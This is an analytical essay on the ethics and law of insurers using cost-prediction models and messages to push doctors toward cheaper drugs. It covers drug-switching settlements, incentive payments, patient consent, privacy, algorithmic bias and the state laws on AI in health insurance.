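Most doctors in the Hawaiian survey had trouble finding out drug prices, and they cannot weigh a price they do not know. A message that supplies the price can strengthen clinical autonomy, because it gives the doctor more information and removes no options. Patients at NYU Langone left many prescriptions for expensive drugs uncollected, which suggests that ignoring cost can also leave patients untreated.

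Professional codes also support considering cost. The AMA's *Physician Stewardship of Health Care Resources* (2022), an opinion in the association's code of ethics, puts the individual patient first but also expects doctors to be "prudent stewards" of society's shared resources. When two treatments offer a patient a similar balance of benefit and harm, the doctor should choose the one that uses fewer resources. The AMA also wants health organisations to make cost data transparent, and doctors to learn how their decisions affect spending. O'Reilly (2012) reported that the AMA adopted the policy in 2012 despite objections that it could limit doctors' ability to speak up for individual patients.

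These arguments support insurers less than they may seem to. The AMA's duty concerns shared resources. Money that a public insurer saves is plainly a shared resource, but money that a private insurer saves is one only if it lowers premiums or pays for care, and insurers publish little evidence about whether it does. The argument about untreated patients supports telling doctors what the patient will pay, but not what the insurer will save.

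The *ACP Ethics Manual* also distinguishes parsimonious care from rationing. Parsimonious care uses the most efficient means of treating the patient, for the patient's good, and any saving is a welcome side effect. A doctor meets this standard by accepting an insurer's suggestion so that the patient can afford the drug, whatever the insurer's motive, but not by accepting the same suggestion to please the insurer.

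### Objections to the insurer as adviser

Wesley J. Smith, a lawyer and consultant to the Center for Bioethics and Culture, objects to any "dual mandate" that makes doctors look after society's interests as well as the patient's. Smith (2012) fears it could create a conflict of interest between doctor and patient. On this view, a cost prompt from a private insurer seems worse, because the interest competing with the patient's is a company's profit.

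An insurer's conflict of interest does not make its claims false. If an insurer says that a generic has the same active ingredient and would save the patient $40 a month, the doctor can check both claims. Doctors also hear constantly from companies that profit from expensive drugs. Drug makers have spent billions of dollars on samples, educational lunches and speaker fees, according to KFF Health News' *WSJ Examines Financial Incentives for Physicians To Switch Patients*. If insurers could not advise doctors about drugs, doctors would be left with the drug makers' side.

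This reply works for a single message but not for a stream of them, because the insurer decides which true messages to send. In the earlier example, moving a patient from drug X to drug Y helps the patient but costs the insurer its rebate. That suggestion is as true and useful as the others, but doctors will probably never receive it, and they cannot tell from the messages they do receive what has been left out. An insurer could answer this objection by promising to send every suitable suggestion that saves the patient money, even when the insurer loses money.

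Doctors may also take a suggestion from the organisation that pays them as an order. Adam Deutsch, a Manhattan cardiologist, told The New York Sun that there was usually no medical reason not to substitute a generic. He still objected to the letters as "an ethical issue, not a clinical one", because a large company was coming between him and his patients. Navathe, Lee and Liao (2019), in *How to Overcome Clinicians’ Resistance to Nudges*, think doctors are especially likely to find nudges patronising or manipulative because they value purpose, autonomy and mastery.

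Doctors declined most of the suggestions in the studies of price prompts, so few seem to feel compelled to accept them. But those suggestions came from hospital software, not an insurer's letter, and Vanderbilt's doctors were far more likely to accept one when the patient's plan did not cover the original drug. An insurer that wants doctors to feel free to decline should tell them that declining has no consequences, and should keep their replies away from the staff who approve drugs, pay doctors and choose the doctors in its network.

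Alerts also take up attention. Vanderbilt's figures imply about 87,000 alerts in a year, of which roughly 59,000 did not lead to a switch. Assuming, for illustration, that each of those took ten seconds, they used about 164 hours of doctors' time, which is little for a large medical centre. The greater danger is that doctors who dismiss price alerts all day will also dismiss a warning about a dangerous interaction. Hospitals can reduce the burden by setting a higher minimum saving or by passing the work to someone else. Harrison and Patel describe a reminder that raised flu vaccination by 6.6% when it went to doctors. In a later study, it went to medical assistants, who prepared the order for the doctor to review, and vaccination rose by 9.5%. Assistants can prepare a change of pharmacy in the same way, but a change of active ingredient needs the doctor's attention.

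A figure from a model creates a different difficulty because it looks like a measurement. Suppose the insurer tells the doctor that drug B adds $250 a month to a patient's predicted cost, as in the earlier heart failure example. The doctor has no way to see that this overstates what the generic would save. *How Should Clinicians' Performance Be Assessed* (Richardson, 2020) argues that doctors must understand the basis of a computer's recommendations, and cites the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 American law. The act makes this only a condition for exempting some decision software from regulation as a medical device, but the principle is sound.

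The AMA goes further and requires independent validation of prediction models in similar patients and settings. Lumiata's test measured how well the model priced employer groups, not how well it chose drugs, so it does not meet this requirement. The insurer could avoid this problem by using the model only to decide where to look for savings. The message would then contain the two drugs' prices, which a doctor or pharmacist can verify, and no attribution.

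### Drug switching at Medco and Caremark

US law enforcers have already dealt with companies that promised savings and asked doctors to switch patients' drugs. Medco Health Solutions was the world's largest pharmacy benefit manager in 2004, with 62 million members. Its pharmacists called doctors who had prescribed a drug outside its preferred list and asked them to change it, according to KFF Health News' *Medco Reaches $29M Settlement With States Over Allegations of Unethical Drug Switching*. Prime Therapeutics' pharmacists use much the same method today.

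Twenty states alleged that Medco sometimes failed to pass the savings from drug switches on to patients or their health plans. Medco also did not tell doctors that the switches would increase the rebates it received, according to the Maine Attorney General's *20 Attorneys General Settle Unfair Trade Practices Claims Against Medco Health Solutions* (2004). Some switches moved patients from other cholesterol drugs to Zocor, after which they usually needed blood tests. The states said that follow-up visits and tests after switches raised costs for plans and patients. Merck, which made Zocor, had owned Medco until the year before the settlement.

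Medco paid $20.2 million to the states, $6.6 million for their fees and costs, and about $2.5 million to patients who had incurred expenses because of the cholesterol drug switches. It did not admit wrongdoing, the Sun Journal reported. The settlement barred Medco from proposing a drug with a higher net cost than the original, or one without a generic when the original had one, and from switching a patient within the same drug class more than once in two years. Doctors had to expressly authorise each switch, and Medco had to tell them about its financial incentives, the saving to the plan and the change in the patient's copayment. It also had to monitor the effects on patients' health and reimburse them for any medical costs a switch caused.

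In 2008 Caremark, now part of CVS Health, settled similar claims with 28 states and the District of Columbia for $41 million. It too denied wrongdoing. According to the Washington State Attorney General, $22 million was for programmes to help people with drug costs, $16.5 million for the states' costs and consumer education, and $2.5 million for patients. Caremark's terms were stricter than Medco's on patients' costs. They generally barred switches that would cost the patient more, while Medco only had to disclose the difference in copayments. A switch from drug Y to drug X that lowered the net price but raised the patient's payment would have met Medco's rule on net cost but broken Caremark's rule on patients' costs.

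Caremark also had to be able to support any savings it claimed, and could not propose replacing a drug whose patent would expire within six months. Later that year, Express Scripts reached a $9.3 million settlement over drug switching. It set aside $200,000 for patients' visits and tests, up to $25 each, according to Legal Newsline's *Express Scripts enters into $9.3 million settlement with states*.

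These cases are still the most useful precedent for Lumiata's proposal, although none produced a finding by a court and the terms bound only the companies that signed. The states objected to false or unproven claims of savings and to hidden gains, not to a payer asking a doctor to change a drug. Their remedy left such requests legal but made the sender disclose what it stood to earn. In effect, the Caremark terms turned parts of the win-win argument into requirements that the patient not pay more and that the company prove the savings exist.

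### Paying doctors to switch

Blue Care Network, a Michigan insurer, paid doctors $100 for each patient who moved to a generic cholesterol drug between January and March 2007, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide to medicines. The replacement was simvastatin, the generic form of Zocor. Many of these patients had been taking Lipitor, which has a different active ingredient.

MediaPost's *Doctors Get Cash To Push Generic Drugs* reports that the insurer paid $2 million to 2,400 doctors, which implies about 20,000 switches at $100 each. The insurer said it saved nearly $5 million and expected members to save $1 million in copayments that year. The insurer therefore saved roughly $250 per patient, though this figure may not subtract the doctor's $100. Each patient saved about $50 in the year, half of what the doctor earned from the switch. Most patients of one doctor in the article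 never knew about the payment.

Other insurers rewarded doctors for their overall rate of generic prescribing instead of for individual switches. Independent Health, in Buffalo, paid a doctor who raised that rate from 40% to 70% an extra 50 cents a month for each member in the doctor's care, or $3,000 a year for a doctor with 500 members. The New York Sun reported that Excellus paid higher office-visit fees to doctors who raised their generic share by 5% but would not disclose the amounts. Health Net saved $3.5 million for each percentage point increase in generic prescribing, and one group of doctors in its scheme earned $30,000 to $40,000 in bonuses.

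The AMA warned in November 2007 that doctors who took such payments could face up to five years in prison under the federal anti-kickback statute (Drug Store News, *AMA warns that doctors could face legal consequences for switching meds*, 2007). That statute covers care that federal programmes such as Medicare pay for, so the legal risk was less clear when patients had private insurance. Insurers defended the schemes in terms close to Lumiata's, saying that lower prices would help people stay on their medicines (KFF Health News, *Health Insurers Push Physicians To Prescribe Generic Drugs*, 2008).

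The doctors The New York Sun interviewed called the insurers' payments bribes, but said they had accepted drug samples and free lunches from drug companies. This inconsistency weakens their complaint, but it does not justify the insurers' payments.

The medical ethicist James Sabin took a more balanced view in *Physician Incentives, Generic Medications, and Ethics* (2008), a post on the blog Health Care Organizational Ethics. He thought Blue Care Network was right to want the switches and right that doctors deserved pay for the time involved. The parent company was a non-profit insurer, so doctors could be reasonably confident that the savings would benefit members rather than investors. But he thought a payment for each switch looked too much like a kickback, especially when patients did not know about it. He preferred higher visit fees for doctors who practise good, cost-effective medicine.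 He also criticised the AMA for saying that doctors should prescribe "solely" on medical grounds, since waste harms everyone who shares the cost. The AMA moved some way toward that view in its 2012 stewardship policy.

Even an increase in visit fees can distort a doctor's decisions if it depends on the drugs they choose, because a doctor just short of a target has the strongest reason to switch the next patient whose case is doubtful. A better solution was a Michigan bill that would have banned incentives for switching but let insurers pay doctors for the time they spent deciding whether a switch suited the patient. Such a fee pays for the doctor's judgement rather than the switch if it is the same whatever the doctor decides.

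The *ACP Ethics Manual* treats paying doctors as a different problem from restricting their choices. Insurers may refuse to cover a drug that costs more than comparably effective treatments, provided that patients have a fair way to appeal. That permits the most restrictive method in the table. But the manual calls it unethical for a doctor to take a kickback from anyone, even though a kickback removes no options. An older AMA opinion, *Financial Incentives and the Practice of Medicine*, said doctors should avoid payment systems that could damage a patient's trust if the patient found out about them. A secret $100 payment for each switch probably fails that test.

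### England's incentive schemes

England's public health service made similar payments openly. Primary Care Trusts, the local bodies that then funded medical services, paid general practices to prescribe particular drugs, mainly statins. Some practices collected points toward a range of prescribing targets, while others received money for reaching a single target or for each patient whose treatment they changed. The payments increased the practices' profits, which the doctors shared, so doctors had a reason to start new patients on the favoured drug and to switch existing patients to it, even though it contained a different active ingredient.

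The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, which represents drug companies, argued that these prescribing incentives broke European law. Article 94 of Directive 2001/83 forbids giving prescribers gifts or money when promoting medicines to them. By 2006 the British medicines regulator had changed its view and held that the article covered only commercial promotion. In February 2010 the European Court of Justice's Advocate General, a legal adviser whose opinion does not bind the judges, sided with the drug companies (Pharmafile, *European Court supports ABPI's prescribing incentives fight*, 2010).

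The European Court of Justice disagreed in *Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry* (case C-62/09), ruling on 22 April 2010 that the article does not prevent national public health authorities from running such schemes to reduce public spending. The court reasoned that a state's health policy has no commercial aim, and that the authorities supervise public health and bear political responsibility for it. As conditions, the authorities must make the scheme public and give health professionals and drug companies the evaluations that establish that the drugs are equivalent. Doctors must still refuse to prescribe a drug that does not suit the patient.

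The judges noted that another drug in the class might sometimes suit a patient better and that a switch might cause harm. They relied on doctors' professional duty to address this. That may be reasonable law, but it does not show that doctors resist the financial incentive, and the court examined no evidence on whether they do. The court interpreted a rule about advertising and did not decide whether paying doctors for each switch is ethical medical practice.

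The ruling is of little help to a private insurer. The judges said the ban on inducements may apply even to independent third parties that act without a commercial purpose. The exemption rested on the special responsibilities of public authorities, which a private insurer does not have. Lumiata's proposal involves no payment to doctors, so the ban would not obviously apply to it. The duty to publish the evidence of equivalence is still worth copying, since American PBMs choose cheaper alternatives by criteria that doctors mostly cannot see.

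### Alerts that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion supplied doctors with medical records software and made its money from drug advertising rather than software sales, according to Dorsey (2020). The software displayed alerts that appeared to offer neutral clinical advice. In January 2020 the company admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid company to influence prescribing through the software.

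According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion asked for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it, and Practice Fusion promoted the deal as a good return on investment. The government alleged more broadly that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for showing them and sometimes drafted the wording. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Dorsey notes that the pain alerts departed from Centers for Disease Control and Prevention guidelines.

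Practice Fusion agreed to pay a criminal fine of $25,398,300 and to forfeit the payment of nearly $1 million. It also agreed to pay $118.6 million to settle civil claims, which covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and false statements about what the software could do. The civil claims remained allegations except for the conduct the company had admitted. An independent body now had to approve any sponsored alert before the company could use it.

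The alert in this case promoted more use of a dangerous drug, whereas Lumiata wanted to replace a more expensive drug with a cheaper one. But in both cases, a party with money at stake reached the doctor at the moment of prescribing, through software that looked impartial. A PBM that prompts doctors to use a drug because its maker pays the largest rebate is doing something uncomfortably similar, though the rebate may lower the insurer's net cost, which an opioid company's payment did not. Doctors would still want to know about the rebate, and the Caremark settlement already required Caremark to tell them when drug makers had funded its promotional material.

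### The same message from four senders

Suppose a doctor reads an accurate message, "A generic would save this patient $40 a month." The sender's identity affects how far the doctor can trust the selection of messages and how hard it is to say no, even though the saving is the same whoever sends it.

A hospital is best placed to give this advice because it holds the medical record and can involve its doctors in setting the rules. Harrison and Patel describe how one radiotherapy department introduced a default against unnecessary daily imaging for cancer patients receiving palliative treatment. The department's leaders made the project one of their quality improvement initiatives for the year. The study team went over the guidelines with all the doctors, told the department about the change and asked for comments afterward. Daily imaging fell by an adjusted 18.6%. But a hospital also employs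 many of its doctors, so it can make refusal uncomfortable. A hospital that sells drugs through its own pharmacy may also earn more from the expensive ones.

A public insurer can more easily defend asking doctors to consider cost, because its savings return to a budget that patients share and voters can remove the politicians responsible for it. But the insurer is still not an expert on the individual patient, and a government short of money may overstate how similar two drugs are. Publishing the evaluations, as the European court required, lets doctors and rival manufacturers challenge such claims.

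A drug maker may openly advertise a cheaper product, and doctors can allow for its interest. Even if all its messages are accurate, they cannot replace neutral advice, because the company will not tell doctors about a competitor's better or cheaper drug. If it pays to have its messages presented as neutral advice, doctors will not know that a drug maker selected the information, which they need to know to judge the selection.

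A private insurer falls between the public insurer and the drug maker. It has a reason to want lower prices, which many patients share, but it keeps much of the saving and has power over which drugs the doctor can easily prescribe. Its message can be acceptable if it shows the patient's saving and the insurer's gain side by side and gives the evidence that the drugs are equivalent, and if the doctor can decline without penalty. The insurer's gain must include what the whole corporation earns from the prescription. If UnitedHealth's insurance business disclosed its saving on a switch but left out what OptumRx earned from the same prescription, the doctor would still not know who was profiting from the advice.

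## Patient welfare, consent and fairness

An insurer that is honest with the doctor can still treat the patient badly. The patient takes the new drug, lives with any side effects and may never see the insurer's message. The sixth premise of the win-win argument therefore also depends on what the patient hears about the switch, how the insurer uses the patient's records, and which patients get the benefits and which bear the risks.

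### Who gains and who bears the risk

Suppose an insurer persuades doctors to move 1,000 stable patients to a cheaper drug in the same class and saves $50 a month on each, or up to $600,000 a year. Everyone pays a flat copayment, so nobody's pharmacy bill changes. The switch has no other effect on 950 patients. Another 45 have side effects or lose some control of their illness, pay $125 for an extra visit and return to the old drug. The other five are hospitalized, which is close to the excess rate of hospitalization that Rabin and colleagues found among veterans who changed inhalers.

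If a hospital stay costs $15,000 and the patients have Jane's plan, each of the five hospitalized patients pays $4,200, made up of a $1,500 deductible and 20% of the remaining $13,500. The 50 patients who had problems pay a total of $26,625. The insurer pays $54,000 toward the hospital stays and still has a net saving of about half a million dollars.

Of the 1,000 patients, 950 lost nothing, five were seriously ill and paid $4,200 as a result, and none saved money at the pharmacy. The average loss of $27 per patient is the wrong measure here because the patients who lost money cannot draw on the insurer's gain.

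Insured people routinely pay for each other's care, but insurance normally pools the cost of illnesses that nobody chose, whereas this programme adds a risk for people who are already ill. A defender could answer that the savings eventually come back to members. Employers respond to rising health costs partly by cutting benefits and holding down wages, according to Georgetown's Center on Health Insurance Reforms, so lower costs might lead to better pay.

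The insurer could make the trade much fairer by paying every cost that a switch causes, as Medco had to do under its 2004 settlement. In this example, that would take less than 5% of the saving. Sharing the saving with patients would also help. With 25% coinsurance, each patient would save $150 a year, against an average extra expense of $27. Patients differ in how much they fear losing control of an illness, so some would accept that offer and others would not, which is a good reason to ask them.

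### What the patient should hear

One view is that ordinary consent to treatment already covers drug changes prompted by a cost-prediction model. A doctor who changes a drug explains its benefits, risks and alternatives, and the patient agrees or refuses. The drug has the same effects whoever suggested it. Doctors also get ideas from colleagues, journals and sales representatives, and nobody expects them to list these influences at every appointment.

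Getting consent through conversation works reasonably well when the doctor and patient are choosing a first treatment together, but less well for a drug the patient already takes. The insurer's fax proposing a switch may arrive between appointments. If the doctor approves it without contacting the patient, the patient may first learn of the change at the pharmacy, without having had a chance to discuss it or consent.

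A doctor who discusses the change but not the reason for it can mislead the patient without saying anything false. A stable patient whose doctor proposes a new drug will naturally assume a medical reason. If they believe the old drug was no longer good enough, they may accept risks they would refuse if they knew the purpose was to save the insurer $50 a month.

Agreeing to give up a drug that works differs from agreeing to start one, because the patient needs to know whether they can switch back. The doctor can prescribe the old drug again, but only the insurer can promise to cover it at the old price. Without that promise, a patient who agrees to "try" the cheaper drug may be agreeing to a permanent switch.

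Before changing a patient's active ingredient, the doctor should tell them that the insurer suggested the change, what the patient and the insurer would each save, that there is no penalty for refusing, and how to return to the old drug. The doctor can say this in half a minute. For a generic with the same active ingredient, a short note with the first supply is probably enough, since the patient has much less to decide.

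Telling patients that their drug was changed to save money could strengthen the nocebo effect that reviewers suspected among patients who switched to biosimilars. Doctors can reduce this effect by explaining the evidence that the drugs are equivalent. Hiding the reason is a poor alternative, because a patient who later learns it from a bill or a newspaper may also distrust the next change.

California law has a model for such a notice. Under the section amended by the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), an insurer that denies, delays or modifies a doctor's request must write to the patient, normally within two business days, giving the clinical reasons and explaining how to file a complaint. The insurer doesn't owe this letter to a patient whose doctor accepts an unprompted suggestion to switch drugs, even though that patient may end up with the same substitute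 as one whose doctor's request was modified.

### What an insurer may do with claims

Insurers collect claims to pay bills, but the main federal privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), lets them do much more with the data. Guidance from HHS, the federal health department, says an insurer may use patients' records for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without their authorisation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2020) defines operations to include work to reduce health costs and contacting doctors and patients with "information about treatment alternatives", which describes a cost prompt almost exactly.

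Patients have little control over this use. The insurer may ask for their consent but does not have to. Patients can request limits, but the insurer can refuse. The insurer must give members a notice of its privacy practices, but the notice describes uses in general and does not warn patients when one of their drugs is under review.

A more useful protection is the duty to limit most disclosures to the minimum necessary. HHS exempts disclosures to doctors for treatment, but a prompt looks more like part of an insurer's operations. If so, it should name the two drugs and their prices, and leave out the member's other diagnoses and predicted cost. It should also go only to the doctor who prescribed the drug, so that a knee surgeon, for example, doesn't learn that the patient takes an antipsychotic.

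If a manufacturer pays an insurer to recommend its product, the insurer loses the usual exemption from the marketing rules and generally needs the patient's authorisation. A rebate probably does not trigger this, because the manufacturer pays it for sales or a good place on the formulary, not for the recommendation. A contract that paid a PBM for each doctor it contacted would be much harder to defend.

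KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) warns that HIPAA does not cover technology companies that obtain health information, such as makers of apps where patients upload their records. This gap matters less for a company like Lumiata, because HIPAA does cover "business associates", the contractors that handle records for an insurer.

Using patients' claims records to tell them about a cheaper drug seems easy to justify, even though they supplied the information for another purpose, because it can help them and the information goes to a doctor who already has most of it. It is harder to assume that patients expect the same records to affect what their employer pays.

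### One member's drugs and a small group's price

The federal definition of operations also includes premium rating, so an insurer may use the same claims to choose drug switches and to price employer groups. Lumiata's design closely links these uses. A group's price estimate starts from the average of its members' predicted costs, and Kshirsagar and colleagues propose explaining the rate to the employer in dollars, using the "specific risk drivers for that group".

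One member whose drug costs $6,000 a month adds about $11 per member per month in a group of 540 and $100 in a group of 60. An employer that learned that $100 of its rate came from a drug for a rare blood disorder might easily work out who takes it. Federal rules let insurers give employers analyses only if the analyses do not disclose protected health information, but removing names may not be enough to conceal a member's identity in a small group.

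Older pricing methods also used members' claims, but they partly protected small groups from the effect of high claims. Actuaries blend a group's past costs with a standard rate based on factors such as age and sex, and give the group's costs less weight when it is small. If that weight were 30%, the $100 would add only $30 to the rate. Lumiata's model uses each member's record, so it improved most on the older method for groups of 500 or fewer and those with short histories. It could therefore add much more of the $100 to a small group's rate.

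More accurate prices are fairer to healthy groups, which otherwise pay too much. The pilot used the model only to recommend rate reductions, so the model would not have raised any group's rate. However, a group with one very ill member could still miss a reduction that a healthier competitor received.

Since 2014, insurers have not been allowed to charge small employers more because of their workers' health (Federal Register, 2013). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fair health insurance premiums* (2020) lets the rate vary only with listed factors, such as the area and whether the plan covers a family. "Small" generally means 50 or fewer employees, so a group of 60 normally falls outside this protection.

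Some small employers also leave the protected market by choosing a "level-funded" plan. They pay their workers' claims themselves and buy stop-loss insurance against very large bills. According to slides from a brokers' association, published by the Maryland Insurance Administration, insurers may consider health risks when pricing these plans. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the employers usually receive monthly claims data and that stop-loss premiums can rise sharply.

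A stop-loss insurer may exclude one person from its policy or set a higher deductible for them, which the benefits consultancy Segal (2026) calls a "laser". Federal rules stop an insurer from excluding an employee with high claims from the group's health policy, as an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) shows. A laser leaves the employee covered but makes the employer pay more of that person's bills.

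The employer then has a direct financial reason to want one employee on a cheaper drug. Even if nobody says so, the employee may feel that refusing a switch raises costs for colleagues. An insurer can reduce this pressure by keeping its pricing staff away from records of who accepted or refused a switch, and by not reporting costs for individual drugs to small groups. It loses little by separating pricing from the switching programme, because it can identify possible switches from a price list without using the pricing model.

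### When cost stands in for need

Many health systems use prediction software to choose patients for extra help, such as more nursing support. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the difference would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

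The software predicted health care costs, and the health systems used the prediction as a measure of illness. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. The software could therefore predict their costs correctly and still understate their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this cut the number of Black patients chosen for extra care by more than half.

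Regulators have since addressed the general problem. In May 2024 the federal health department issued rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) explains that insurers covered by these rules must keep checking tools that support clinical decisions for the risk of discrimination, and must reduce that risk. KFF reports that the Trump administration did not finalise a separate 2024 proposal on bias in the AI used by Medicare Advantage plans.

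Lumiata's team cited the 2019 study but could not test their model for racial bias because the insurer had not supplied ethnicity data. They expected the effect on pricing to be "less significant" because their model predicts a financial outcome rather than a clinical one.

For pricing, this is a reasonable argument. An insurer setting a premium wants to know the cost itself, so cost isn't standing in for something else. A group whose members use little care would get a lower rate, which Kshirsagar and colleagues mention as a possible benefit to minority patients. But the argument doesn't extend to the drug suggestion. When an insurer uses predicted cost to decide whose doctor gets a message meant to make medicine affordable, cost stands in for need, as it did in the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

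Lumiata's format for patient records has a postcode field. If the insurer had filled it in, the team could have compared the model's errors between richer and poorer areas, even without ethnicity data. The test would have been crude, since areas are mixed, but it could have revealed a large problem.

The drug suggestion could miss the patients most in need. In an invented example, three patients have the same prescription for a drug that costs $300 a month, and an equivalent costs $30 a month. Each patient is assumed to collect the cheaper drug every month if it is prescribed.

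| Patient | Months collected now | Spending on the drug now | Change in yearly spending after the switch | Extra months of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12 | $3,600 | $3,240 less | 0 |
| Ben | 6 | $1,800 | $1,440 less | 6 |
| Cara | 0 | $0 | $360 more | 12 |

A ranking by possible savings puts Ann first and Cara last, the reverse of a ranking by extra treatment. In practice Cara would not be on the list, because she has no claims for the drug. Paying for her medicine would also add to the insurer's spending, unless the treatment kept her out of hospital. If poorer patients more often resemble Ben and Cara, the programme would help them least, although the NYU Langone trial found the largest gains in filled prescriptions in poor areas.

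Ranking by predicted total cost would also concentrate the messages on the sickest patients and their doctors. Illinois has addressed a similar problem in billing with a law that takes effect in 2028. Insurers may not single out doctors who treat patients with complex or chronic conditions for payment cuts, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

### Who answers for a bad switch

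Suppose a doctor accepts an insurer's suggestion to switch a patient with weak lungs to a cheaper inhaler, and she goes into hospital because she cannot use it. The doctor signed the prescription, but the insurer chose the patient, its pharmacy benefit manager decided that the two inhalers were alternatives, and a software company may have built the model used to select her. Each of them can say that someone else made the decision, and the patient will most likely blame the doctor.

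California's SB 1120 states that nothing in the section it amends makes an insurer a "health care provider" for the purposes of other laws it lists. Most of those laws limit malpractice lawsuits, for instance by capping damages, so the clause does not excuse insurers from liability and denies them some protections that doctors have. A patient would still probably need a legal ground other than ordinary malpractice to sue the insurer over a suggestion.

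Employees can look instead to ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefits, which requires employers and others who run a plan to act in members' interests and monitor their contractors. An insurer or PBM with such a duty would struggle to defend a switch that raised a patient's payment to win a rebate. However, KFF notes that members have not yet succeeded in suing employers for breaching these duties in their health plans. The Department of Labor obtained a compensation fund from a large claims administrator accused of automatically denying claims in bulk, but that case concerned refusals rather than drug switches.

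A sensible rule would hold each party responsible for what it could have checked. The insurer should be responsible for the prices, the evidence that the drugs are equivalent, and any warning in its own claims records, such as an earlier attempt at the cheaper drug. The doctor should be responsible for facts that only the doctor could know, such as how forcefully the patient can breathe in. This requires the insurer to keep a record of every message and why it chose the patient.

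### What the laws on AI in coverage decisions require

State insurance regulators surveyed 93 insurers and found that 84% used AI or machine learning, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Among companies selling individual major medical insurance, 71% used or were exploring it for managing the use of care, 68% for prior authorisation and 61% for disease management programmes.

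Lawmakers have focused mainly on refusals of care. SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, requires software that reviews treatment requests to consider the patient's own clinical history and not only group data. The software must not replace the doctor's decisions, discriminate or cause harm. Insurers must review its results periodically and let regulators inspect it. Only a licensed professional may deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity.

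Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2026, joining California, Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland (RISE, *AI health insurance laws*, 2026). In September, Connecticut announced further rules for its state employees' health plans (Golvala, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*, 2026). According to The National Law Review, Utah will require insurers from January 2027 to tell the state, doctors and members about their use of AI in reviewing requests, while Iowa's law has no such requirement.

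None of these laws seems to have been written with drug suggestions in mind. The table shows the status of the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it governs | Does it reach an unprompted drug suggestion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | In force | Software that reviews requests for covered care | Apparently not |
| Texas SB 815 | Enacted | Automated refusals | No |
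| Washington SB 5395 | In force since June 2026 | Denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds | Probably not |
| Colorado HB 1139 | From January 2027 | Reviews of care by insurers and PBMs | Probably not |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Issued in 2023 | Decisions about medical necessity | No |
| Federal Section 1557 rules | Issued in 2024 | Discrimination by tools that support clinical decisions | Probably, if the insurer receives federal funds |
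| Insurance regulators' model bulletin | Basis for guidance in at least 25 states | Decisions affecting consumers that an insurer makes with AI | Possibly |

The rules on AI in California's SB 1120 apply to the review of "requests for covered health care services", and the law firm Fenwick reads them the same way. An insurer that writes to a doctor about a drug the patient already takes is not reviewing a request, so its message could fall outside the law. If the doctor asks for prior authorisation and the insurer replies by proposing a cheaper drug, the rules probably apply.

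Texas law forbids automated systems to make an "adverse determination" but allows them to provide administrative support, according to the American Medical Association.

State laws also don't cover many patients. Most workers with employer insurance are in plans where the employer pays the claims, and KFF expects ERISA to override state AI rules for those plans. Lumiata's 14 million members were in fully insured plans, which states can regulate. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while keeping general consumer protection, and KFF calls the future of the state rules an open question.

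There is a fair case for leaving suggestions unregulated. These laws mainly require a qualified person, not software, to make the decision, and a doctor who can decline a suggestion already meets that requirement. Heavy rules might also discourage insurers from sending accurate prices that patients would welcome.

A doctor's review protects patients from bad suggestions but not from an unfair choice of whom to help, because no single doctor can see that a programme passes over people like Cara. SB 1120's requirements on discrimination, harm, data use and inspection would apply to suggestions with little change. Lawmakers could extend them to any message in which an insurer proposes changing a member's treatment, and leave out the rules about who may deny care.

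### Comparing the safeguards

Insurers could rank cases by what the patient would save without waiting for new laws. This is probably the most useful change, because it alters who receives a prompt before anyone takes a risk. It removes patients who have reached their spending cap or pay the same flat copayment for both drugs. Ann, Ben and Cara would each save $67.50 a month under 25% coinsurance, so the insurer could rank them equally on savings and give priority to those with missed refills. It would still need prescription records from a hospital or doctor to find Cara. The insurer would also have to give up the switches from which it alone would profit.

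A ban on prompts to switch drugs for stable, high-risk patients would prevent the worst harm most directly. It could cover people recently in hospital and those taking drugs with a narrow safe range. But it could also keep affordable drugs from people who need them, such as a transplant patient who skips doses because of the price. The insurer could avoid this by defining "stable" as a year of on-time refills, which it can check in its claims data. Prompts would still be allowed for patients with gaps in their refills, and their specialist would decide on any change.

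Disclosure costs the least but leaves most of the work to patients, who may be ill, busy or reluctant to question their doctor. It also does not change whom the insurer selects. But if patients can see that a switch would save the insurer $50 a month and save them nothing, many will refuse, and the insurer will have to offer them a share of the savings.

Audits of outcomes are necessary because the other safeguards rely on predictions about who will do well. But an audit of hospital stays would usually be too small to detect harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of patients hospitalised from 15.6% to 16.1%, roughly the difference among the veterans, an insurer would need about 84,000 switched patients and as many similar patients who had not switched. If a programme that switched 1,000 patients found no rise, that would be very weak evidence that switching was safe.

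Insurers should count early signs of trouble, such as patients who return to the old drug or stop treatment. About 1,000 patients in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 14% in the share who stop treatment. Regulators could pool hospital data from several insurers to look for rarer harms, and compare the results by race and income. An insurer should also decide before it starts what rate of returning or stopping would make it suspend the programme, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result while it is saving money.
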